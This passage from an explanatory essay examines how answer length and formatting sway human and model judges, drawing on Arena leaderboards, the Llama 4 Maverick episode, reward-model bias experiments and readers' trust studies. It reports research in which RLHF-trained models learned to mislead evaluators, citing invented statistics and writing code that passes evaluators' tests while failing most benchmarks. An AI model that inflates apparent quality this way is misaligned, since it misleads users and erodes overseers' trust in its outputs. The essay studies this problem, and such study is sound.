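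In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates don't control for which model wrote each answer, so very positive answers may have won partly because stronger models wrote more of them.

Arena has recorded no newer style coefficients in its changelog. It publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. For search, it made the ranking without style control the default in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. A reader of search results may care more about sources than about a full explanation. A single length coefficient can't be right for both search and chat, and may not be right for every question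 within either one.

In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections to the regression for votes from a new source, some ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage a model had when its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier answers in the chat. An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality, so correcting for position doesn't penalize a good model. Correcting for length could, because an answer needs some length to be useful.

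### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, collects votes inside its own chat application. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison with another one. They can decline before seeing the answers. If they accept, both answers appear side by side without the models' names, and the user picks one or marks both as good or both as bad. The conversation then continues from the preferred answer, which gives users some reason to choose with care.

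When two answers differed in length by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of comparisons and the shorter one won 20%. The remaining 13% or so should be ties. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

This effect is much larger than the one for a typical Arena pair, but a difference of 2,000 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, is also very large. Two answers that differ this much in length probably attempt different things, such as a complete draft of a letter and a few tips on writing one. The percentages are uncorrected, so they also include differences between the models.

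Scale AI's regression controls for differences in tokens, formatting and loading time. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The Gemini models had written the longest answers. Controlling for formatting raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3 often returned plain text when Scale AI called it through its API, so its low rank had partly reflected how its answers looked on the screen.

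Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI tentatively suggests that people don't enjoy waiting but unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer. Psychologists have tested this idea with other signs of effort. Unlike a longer answer, a delay gives users nothing more to read or check, so it can influence their votes only through what they infer from it.

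A simpler explanation, though, is that slower models may do more work and give better answers. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking helped on harder prompts but made little difference on easier ones, and most prompts were easy.

The control for loading time is hard to interpret. It moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and the ordinary version from second to fourth. If thinking improved some answers while slowing them down, the correction would have removed part of that improvement along with any irrational preference for waiting.

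The preference for long answers doesn't come from a small group of enthusiasts, since 95% of the comparisons came from people who made fewer than 20 each. These people were not typical of the public, though. Their median age was 31, and 89% had at least some college education. Only 12% of their prompts were about coding and 4% about reasoning, so the results mostly concern conversation, general questions and writing.

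Scale AI keeps the votes private so that developers can't train their models on them, but outside researchers therefore can't check the figures or try different controls. Arena releases a fraction of its data, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* publishes its ranking code, including the part that handles style. Neither leaderboard randomized length or formatting, and Scale AI acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the correlations.

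### Llama 4 Maverick

If voters reward length and formatting, a developer can gain votes by supplying them. Meta promoted the April 2025 release of Llama 4 Maverick by citing a high ranking in Arena. That ranking was for an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control.

After complaints, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

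Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, leaving it 27 places above the released one. Ranks make this gap look bigger than it is, since many models had nearly equal scores. Even so, counting tokens, headers, lists and bold text apparently missed much of what voters liked about the customised model. They may have liked its content as well as its tone, since the experimental Maverick also fell when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for tone and emojis along with style. In votes that LMArena released in July 2025, the experimental version still ranked ninth without style control, behind several newer models.

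Voters may have been right to prefer the customised experimental version. A chatbot can be friendlier and lay out its answers better without being less accurate, and users benefit from enjoying it. Calling this version worse would require comparing the accuracy and usefulness of both versions' answers to the same questions, and votes on style can't replace that comparison.

A developer can also optimise for votes without special training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores in Arena. A developer who tests ten variants and publishes only the winner has selected for whatever voters favour, including length. In *AlpacaFarm*, keeping the best-scoring of sixteen answers similarly led to longer answers.

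Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer who wants a model listed shortly before its release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the public version. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This requirement would have prevented the confusion over Maverick, but a developer can still tune a model for votes and release that same model.

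### Bold text, lists and emojis

Arena's regressions measure formatting as it occurs in the answers people vote on. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared people, GPT-4 and reward models, and tested the models directly with altered answers.

To measure people's preferences, the researchers counted how often each feature appeared in the preferred and rejected answers in 49,865 Arena comparisons. They did the same with GPT-4's verdicts in AlpacaEval. They then built 200 pairs for each feature by removing it from answers that contained it and keeping the rest the same. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A judge that ignored the feature would score about 50%.

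| Feature | People: preferred / rejected answers with it | GPT-4: preferred / rejected answers with it | GPT-4 Turbo on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 80.5% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 87.3% |
| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 86.8% |

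Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour bold text, lists and exclamation marks, GPT-4 usually more strongly. They also conclude that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. The emoji finding is consistent with Arena's own analysis, in which the emoji coefficient is near zero.

The figures for people are weaker evidence than those in the last column. The answers people preferred averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the rejected ones, so the preferred answers had more room for lists and bold text. Better models may also use more formatting. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is also limited because the two sets contain different questions and models. In AlpacaEval, every answer is compared with the same baseline. If that baseline wins often and uses a lot of bold text, bold text will be common among the winners regardless of whether the judge prefers it.

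The matched pairs avoid these problems because length and content stay nearly the same. Links are an exception, since removing one can take away a source the reader might want. But people didn't judge the matched pairs, so we can't tell from this test how their preferences compare.

Six other models, most of them reward models, judged the same pairs. Five chose the bold version at least 77% of the time, and the sixth chose it 37.5% of the time. The rate at which they chose the version with emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. The reward models therefore differ most on emojis, which hardly affect people's votes. A policy that learns to use emojis from one of these reward models may be learning a quirk of that model's training data.

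Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model picks up a formatting bias. They started with about 71,600 preference pairs and removed those that contained the feature they were testing. They trained one reward model on the rest, and others after adding a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. Adding 0.7%, at most about 500 pairs, raised how often the reward model chose lists from 51% to 77.5%, and bold text from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, about a hundred pairs were enough to reach 71.5%.

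So few examples could have such an effect partly because every other list had been removed from the data and the added pairs were all consistent with one another. Ordinary preference data should be harder to bias, since formatted answers sometimes lose in it, but rare features are still vulnerable. If only a few hundred answers in a dataset contain emojis, a few raters who strongly like or dislike emojis can determine what the reward model learns about them.

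Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 model that already tended to use bold text and lists. Training increased its use of both with each of their four reward models, including the one whose data contained no such formatting. The increase was greater when the model kept generating new answers during training for the reward model to score. If the reward model gives answers with an extra list a higher score, training on new answers can quickly reinforce the use of lists.

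Zhang and colleagues also adapted ODIN's method, replacing the length head with one for formatting. The reward model then chose answers with bold text 50.5% of the time, down from 89%, and answers with lists 53% of the time, down from 92.5%. Its accuracy on RewardBench fell by about a point on ordinary chat but rose by 4.6 points on reasoning, with smaller changes elsewhere. A reward model can therefore lose most of its bias toward formatting and still distinguish good content from bad. The researchers had removed test pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, so the result doesn't show whether the formatting itself was useful.

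### When structure helps a reader

Whether formatting helps depends on what the reader will do with the answer. A numbered list helps someone installing a program, who needs the steps in order and has to find the right place again after each one. A table helps someone choosing between three phones by price, weight and battery life. But in an explanation of why a war began, bullet points can separate causes from effects and drop the words that connect them.

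Researchers have used matched answers to test whether people prefer formatting, but only on a small scale. The two readers in *Judging the Judges* slightly preferred the formatted versions, but they judged too few pairs to rule out chance. The people in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues must have chosen the list in most pairs, since they seldom disagreed with reward models that nearly always chose it. These results are consistent with a real preference that is stronger for some kinds of content than for others. Neither study measured whether the formatting helped anyone understand or use the answer.

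Formatting is also an unlikely form of overjustification. In the NumPy example, the evaluator learned something from the long printout that was missing from the silent log. A bold heading doesn't show which sources a model checked. It can lower the underestimation error by drawing a hurried reader's attention to a good point in the fourth paragraph, but then it also saves the reader time, which raises J. To meet the definition, the layout would have to reveal good work and still leave the reader worse off, perhaps by breaking up an argument so badly that the reader could see its merits but not follow its logic.

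A better test would randomly show people the same content in plain or formatted form and have them find a fact or follow the instructions before voting. Votes for formatting would be justified if it made people faster or more accurate. Otherwise, they would reflect taste or a misleading cue.

Asking voters to rate accuracy separately from style may not work. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of how people and language models evaluate answers, found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. It therefore proposes scoring each quality separately. Separate scores considerably improved language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations.

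## Whether longer answers inform readers or only impress them

Overjustification and deceptive inflation can both lead raters to prefer an answer. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which answers are correct and ask readers which ones they trust. Extra length lowers the underestimation error E− if it makes readers trust correct answers more, and raises the overestimation error E+ if it makes them trust wrong answers more.

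### Trust in right and wrong answers

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Some readers see short answers, and others see long versions with the same conclusions. Each reader accepts or rejects every answer. A right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one is worth nothing, but readers value any answer they accept at 1 point.

| Per 100 answers | Short | Long |
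|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 54 |
| Right answers rejected (E−) | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong answers accepted (E+) | 16 | 28 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Apparent quality (J_obs): all answers accepted | 61 | 82 |
| True quality (J): all right answers | 60 | 60 |

Readers accept 61 of the short answers, almost exactly the number that are right. But they misjudge 31 of the short answers, accepting some wrong ones and rejecting a nearly equal number of right ones. A researcher who compared only average trust with average accuracy would think these readers judged the chatbot very well.

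The long answers change both errors. Readers accept 90% of the right answers instead of 75%, and 70% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. Apparent quality rises by 21 points, while true quality stays at 60. This is deceptive inflation because E+ and J_obs both rise, but it isn't yet overjustification because J hasn't fallen. If the longer answers also have a drawback for readers, such as taking more time to read, J falls and the answers meet both definitions.

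Readers are more willing to accept long answers regardless of content, so they misjudge 34 of them, compared with 31 of the short ones. The fall in E− therefore doesn't mean that readers have learned anything.

Suppose a different kind of long answer helped readers spot mistakes, so that they accepted 54 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. They would misjudge 14 answers but accept 62, only one more than with the short answers. Training on their ratings would therefore reward informative detail with one extra point per hundred answers, and detail that only convinces with 21.

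### Why preferences can't settle it

*Style Over Substance* meets half of this test's requirements, because it compares answers with known errors. GPT-4 wrote correct answers of roughly 100 words and others of the same length with one minor factual error, such as a wrong number or a made-up name. Raters preferred answers with factual errors to overly short ones, which suggests that length can outweigh accuracy.

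But the ratings in *Style Over Substance* don't show what the raters believed. A rater who preferred the flawed answer may have missed the error and overestimated the answer, or may have noticed it and decided that a full answer with one wrong date was still more useful than a fragment, which could be a sensible choice. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask raters whether each answer was correct as well as which one was better.

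Hu and colleagues tried to split the preference itself into two parts. They propose that the quality a judge *e* sees in an answer *z* to a question *x* depends on the sum of its desirability D and its information mass H:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the answer is to someone who knows the question.

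Hu and colleagues used prompts to vary the information in an answer, measured by entropy, separately from its other qualities. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo for biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic answers, they kept the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, strongly preferred the ordinary ones. When they asked for concise or detailed answers without changing the other qualities, the win rate rose with the entropy. Entropy also rose with the number of words, so they attribute the effect of length mainly to information. Ten reward models also ranked detailed answers first, ordinary ones second and concise ones last on average scores.

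This explains why a judge might prefer a longer answer, but not whether the judge should. A made-up statistic can be as hard to predict as a real one, so it can add just as much information mass. Desirability has a similar problem, because an error the judge doesn't notice won't make the judge less likely to accept the answer. Both describe how good an answer looks (J_obs). Hu and colleagues varied length through their prompts but did not compare the judge's trust in correct and incorrect answers, so their experiment measures neither E+ nor E−.

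The experiment shows that extra information couldn't make up for serious faults in an answer. But GPT-4 Turbo had produced those faults on request, and they were probably much easier to notice than ordinary mistakes.

### The same answer with a longer explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came much closer to the invented example in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They varied the length of an explanation while keeping the answer the same, and they knew whether the answer was right.

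GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each model then explained its answers at different lengths. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The explanations also expressed three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure".

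179 people each read explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so differences between the questions couldn't explain an effect of length. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

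Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident. Their data fitted a real difference in confidence between long and short explanations 25 times better than no difference, a ratio called a Bayes factor. For short explanations compared with the nine-word version, the Bayes factor was over 100.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the probability that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version. The data were about four times as likely if these scores did not truly differ as if they did.

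Steyvers and colleagues don't report the effect of length separately for right and wrong answers. But people could barely tell the two apart at either length, so longer answers probably raised their confidence in both by about the same amount. If so, both errors changed. For example, if length added 10 percentage points of confidence to every answer, and 55% of the answers were right, as they were for GPT-3.5, E− would fall by 5.5 points and E+ would rise by 4.5.

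In a separate experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. Those who judged the multiple-choice answers were already overconfident. Their estimates of GPT-3.5's accuracy were off by an average of 26 percentage points.

The long and short versions also differed in content. For a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. The long "not sure" explanation included a doubt, followed by reasons the answer was probably right. The short one ended with a different answer, so readers had good reason to trust the long version more, regardless of its length. Differences like this could account for part of the gain in confidence, at least for explanations meant to sound unsure.

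The extra text was so uninformative partly because the prompt gave the model its chosen answer and asked it to justify that answer, right or wrong. The explanation therefore wasn't a record of checks the model had made earlier. Even if E− fell, this was not overjustification in the full sense, which requires the fall to come from revealing hidden good work.

The readers also had little means of checking what they read, and for the trivia questions they were instructed not to look anything up. After seeing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the explanations than those who didn't.

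Readers can still learn from a written answer how far to trust it. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers separated right from wrong fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, but the models' longer explanations didn't convey this information. When the researchers selected explanations whose stated confidence matched those probabilities, readers scored 0.65 to 0.69.

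### Readers who can check

Programmers have an advantage over readers of a trivia answer because they can run the code in an answer to see if it works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied how well programmers judge ChatGPT's answers. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions.

The researchers first examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the site. They found errors in 52% of the answers, and repetitive, irrelevant or unnecessary text in 77%. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the accepted human-written answers.

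They then gave 12 programmers 20 minutes each to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow. The pairs came from eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The programmers could search the web and run code, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

Even with these tools, participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said that comprehensive, readable solutions with logical explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. This suggests that thorough-looking text contributes to overestimation. But nobody judged shorter versions of the same answers, so we can't tell how many errors the participants would have caught without the extra text. They may also be wrong about what convinced them. Kabir and colleagues don't report how often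 participants rejected correct answers, so E− is unknown.

The participants were not generally won over by ChatGPT. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, concise and useful. When they did prefer ChatGPT's answer, though, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, or 62.5%, so the participants did not prefer its answers mainly when they were right. (The comparison is rough, because most participants didn't get through all eight questions.)

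To find errors, ten participants looked for flaws in the reasoning, seven searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation, and all of them ran code from at least one answer. According to Kabir and colleagues, participants often missed errors when checking required running a program or reading long documentation. Detail can help programmers catch errors when it points to a specific line of code they can test, but a long definition of a familiar concept gives them nothing to test.

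Wordiness may have been a slightly useful clue to correctness. ChatGPT's answers to popular questions were correct more often than its answers to unpopular ones (55% compared with 42%) and also wordy more often (84% compared with 72%). Kabir and colleagues think ChatGPT had more information about popular topics in its training data. These figures compare groups of questions, so they don't show that the wordier of two answers to the same question is more likely to be right.

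Kabir and colleagues used the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, so its error rate is weak evidence about newer models. A lower error rate changes the effect of greater trust. If a chatbot got 90 of 100 answers right instead of 60, and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the invented example, longer answers would lower E− from 22.5 to 9 and raise E+ from 4 to 7. Readers would misjudge 16 answers instead of 26.5, even though they would be no better at spotting mistakes.

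Greater trust in longer answers can therefore mislead people about a weak model but correct their underestimation of a strong one. Counting readers' misjudgments isn't enough to decide which outcome is better, because accepting a wrong medical answer may do much more harm than doubting a right one. Readers who already know that a model is reliable may also trust its short answers, so longer answers would have little underestimation to correct.

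### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a model learns from readers' approval, which the experiments with readers don't show. It compared the same models before and after this training, on tasks with known correct answers.

For one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers used PPO to train one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the other task, a model wrote short Python programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

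People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. The 35 people who judged arguments were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per answer. The ten people who judged programs were students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

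Training raised people's approval of the model's answers but barely changed correctness, and it made people worse at judging the answers. Wen and colleagues report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

Their other figures allow an estimate of the change in each error, which the last two columns of the table give in whole points per 100 answers. Approval minus correctness equals E+ − E−, and the share of answers that people misjudge equals E+ + E−. If correctness stays the same, the change in E+ is half of (change in misjudged answers + change in approval), and the change in E− is half of (change in misjudged answers − change in approval).

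| Task and training reward | Approval | Misjudged answers | False positive rate | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, people's judgments | +6.0 | +15.6 | 41.0% → 65.1% | +11 | +5 |
| Arguments, Arena votes | +9.4 | +7.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8 | −1 |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14 | 0 |

E+ and approval rose in all three cases, so each trained model shows deceptive inflation relative to the model before training. E− hardly changed in two cases and rose in the other. Any small gain in correctness would raise the E− estimates slightly. These results give little support to overjustification, since approval rose because people accepted more wrong answers rather than because they recognised more right ones.

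The result doesn't seem to be due to evaluators trying less hard. They used the full three minutes for the arguments before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors when judging the trained model's output, so the result wasn't due to a few unusually gullible people.

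It isn't clear whether length contributed to the change, because Wen and colleagues neither varied the length of the answers nor corrected for it. They attribute the change to other features of the answers. In one example about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Training that rewards invented evidence could lengthen answers, since the evidence takes up space, but a single false statistic can also mislead a reader in a short answer.

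Wen and colleagues distinguish their finding from the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues reported. They list that growth among earlier cases in which a model exploited its reward without misleading people. But Singhal and colleagues used judge models to compare the answers, so their experiment didn't test whether the longer ones would mislead a person.

### Detail that exposes mistakes

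The models' answers before training provide some evidence that detail can help readers catch mistakes. In one case, the model chose the wrong answer but began its explanation by defending the other answer, and only later argued for its own choice. The evaluator noticed the contradiction, which would not have appeared in an answer without an explanation. After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, so its explanations contained fewer such clues.

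Something similar happened with the programs. Before training, the model more often divided its code into small functions with separate jobs, so evaluators could find the faulty part by reading. After training, its incorrect programs had fewer such functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators had to rely more on tests they wrote themselves, which the trained model's programs were good at passing. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, and the earlier model's program often failed the first one.

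These examples don't compare detailed answers with bare ones, and Wen and colleagues chose them to illustrate how readers went wrong. The measurements of program structure cover many more cases, but they don't isolate its effect on readers. Still, the examples suggest why training might remove useful detail. An explanation that exposes a mistake lowers the answer's rating, so training for approval favours explanations that hide mistakes, even if explanations that expose them would serve readers better.

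Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for choosing the right answer or passing all the tests. They had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards. People's confidence also became better calibrated when they judged programs.

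For the questions about passages, however, this reward gave the model no incentive to explain itself well. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure, which Wen and colleagues count as not approving. More of the model's answers were now correct, so readers were probably underrating a good number of them. Overjustification requires this kind of underestimation as a starting point. A better explanation could have shown readers why those answers were right, and whether it would count as overjustification depends on how much value the answers lost by including it.

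## What extra length costs, and whether it works as a signal

Extra text in an answer can take up a reader's time, cost them money and reduce accuracy. It counts as overjustification only if these harms outweigh the benefit to the reader, because the definition requires a lower true return J. If a chatbot adds a paragraph about Jupiter's storms to a one-word answer, a reader who wanted only the planet's name is worse off in the theory's sense, but one who enjoys learning about the storms is not.

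*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), a study of answer length and energy use, acknowledges that the ideal length varies significantly between people, and that creative writing and explanations of critical decisions need longer answers. It recommends short answers by default, with more detail for users who ask. It is therefore easiest to show that extra length is a drawback on questions where almost everyone wants a short answer.

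### Reading time and the price of tokens

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* presents a benchmark of 304 prompts of this kind. Some are unclear, such as a row of dots, and need only a brief request for clarification. Others ask for a single fact or line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest adequate answer and counted how many more characters each of 76 models wrote. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word. DeepSeek-V3.2 added a list covering Jupiter's size, mass, composition and most famous storm, and a sentence repeating the answer.

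The table shows the median number of extra characters for five of the ten tersest models.

| Model | Unclear prompt | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 61.5 | 41 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote the least unnecessary text on average of all 76 models, so more capable models don't have to be wordier. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones wrote only slightly more unnecessary text (a correlation of 0.21). The same model could be terse with one kind of request and wordy with another. GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI made for programming, added the most unnecessary text when the user wanted one line of code.

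The benchmark calculates the cost of this text by multiplying the extra tokens by the developer's price per token. If each answer contains 300 unnecessary characters, or about 75 tokens, the extra text costs 75 cents per thousand answers at $10 per million tokens. Those characters make about 50 words, which take 12 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, or 200 minutes for all thousand answers. If the reader's time is worth $20 an hour, the reading costs about $67, almost 90 times as much as the tokens. Even someone who reads only a tenth of the extra text loses about $6.70 worth of time. The price of tokens matters more to a company that processes millions of answers automatically.

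These figures measure excess length, not a loss in J. The researchers decided what a sufficient answer was and didn't ask users whether they minded the extra text. But probably few users who ask how to count the lines in a file want two paragraphs with the command.

### Longer explanations and confused students

Length may also make an answer harder to understand. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations between university students taking a course on artificial intelligence and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. The students used the tutor for help with programming assignments.

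The researchers found 1,718 moments, from 152 students, when a student was still confused after an explanation. They compared the tutor's next reply with the student's next message. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels for confusion and understanding closely matched those of two people on a sample.

The tutor's replies averaged 442 words. Each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding and 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. Students showed signs of understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies, compared with 6.1% of the longest quarter. They were confused again after 20.8% of the shortest quarter and 30.1% of the longest.

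Replies with an analogy, comparison or example also had about twice the odds of leading to understanding, after accounting for length. But only 5.2% of replies contained one, so a tutor could write a long reply without the kind of detail that seemed to help.

Sharmin and colleagues warn that long replies may not have caused the confusion. A harder problem can lead the tutor to write more and also make the student more likely to stay confused. Their measure of understanding is also indirect, because it counts students who changed the subject without expressing further confusion, and some of them may have given up. Randomly assigning long or short replies to students with the same question would show whether the extra words do harm.

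### Errors in the added text

A longer answer gives a model more chances to be wrong. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, at lengths from about 100 to 500 words. A language model split each biography into facts and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in the 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

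Suppose a biography contains one fact for every ten words. The short version has 10 facts, of which 0.55 are wrong on average, and the long one has 50, of which 4.75 are wrong. The extra 400 words add about 36 correct facts and 4 errors. If the reader wants a full biography, the extra length raises J as long as one error does less harm than about 8.5 correct facts do good. If the reader only wants to know where the person was born, the extra facts are worth nothing, and the errors and reading time lower J.

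Part of the measured decline could come from errors in checking the facts. The method counts a fact as wrong if neither Wikipedia nor one Google search supports it. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts, which are harder to confirm even when they are true. The method agreed with human checkers on 89% of a sample of 786 facts, so a decline of a few percentage points is close to what this bias could produce.

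Zhao and colleagues also tested why accuracy falls. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by giving Harrison Ford the wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. The later sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% after the original opening, so the early error did not cause more errors later. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. The researchers conclude that the model uses its more reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones.

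*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared models' answers to single questions with their answers to longer queries that asked for the same facts together. Almost all the models were less accurate in the long answers. Because the facts requested were the same, the need to find extra facts can't fully explain why longer answers are less accurate. The models also did worse on facts that came later in the request, and errors tended to follow errors. One mistake may have led to the next, or the model may only have known little about the subject.

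Long replies may also harm the rest of a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), simulated users revealed a task to a model piece by piece. The researchers compared conversations in which the same model worked on the same task but wrote replies of different lengths. On five of six tasks, performance was 10% to 50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. Harder tasks can't explain this difference, but a model could write more because a conversation is already going wrong, so the long replies may have been a result of failure as well as a cause.

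### Judge scores and tests with known answers

If preference training made answers better overall, tests with known answers should show some of the improvement. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) combined 19 such tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into one benchmark, SOS-Bench. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO and compared the results with scores from Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a judge model. The table shows the change in percentage points for three models, each fine-tuned on different data before DPO.

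| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge's scores rose for all three models, while their world knowledge declined slightly. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. The Magpie model's safety clearly improved, so its preference training wasn't only cosmetic, but it gained only five points in safety compared with 23 from the judge.

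The researchers then altered the Magpie model's answers to test how each change affected the judge's score. Making every answer as concise as possible lowered the score by 63%, although the language model rewriting the answers was told to keep all factual claims. Making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered the score by only 13%, while an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge's instructions listed both correctness and conciseness among the criteria. In a separate comparison across four judges, ratings for style correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict, while ratings for conciseness had a correlation of about 0.1.

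SOS-Bench shows that judges can give a model a higher score after its world knowledge has declined slightly. It doesn't show that the added text lowered J. DPO changes the whole model, so the decline may be unrelated to answer length, and the comparison lacks a reference policy that does the same work more briefly. The compressed answers come closer to such a reference, but Feuer and colleagues measured only how the judge rated them, not how well they served readers. The experiments also used one small model, one set of preference data and one judge benchmark. Still, at least for these models, the results rule out treating a higher judge score as evidence that J has gone up.

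### Agents that report on their work

The extra characters that GPT-5.1-Codex wrote around a line of code could not have revealed much hidden work, because the user could see the line. When an agent edits files and runs programs, the user may see little of what it did, so its report can provide evidence of that work.

Emmons extended his example of the robot in a room without a camera so that it washes the dishes and then comes out carrying a clean porcelain plate. The plate shows that the robot did the work, but bringing it out takes time, leaves the plate in the wrong place and risks breaking it.

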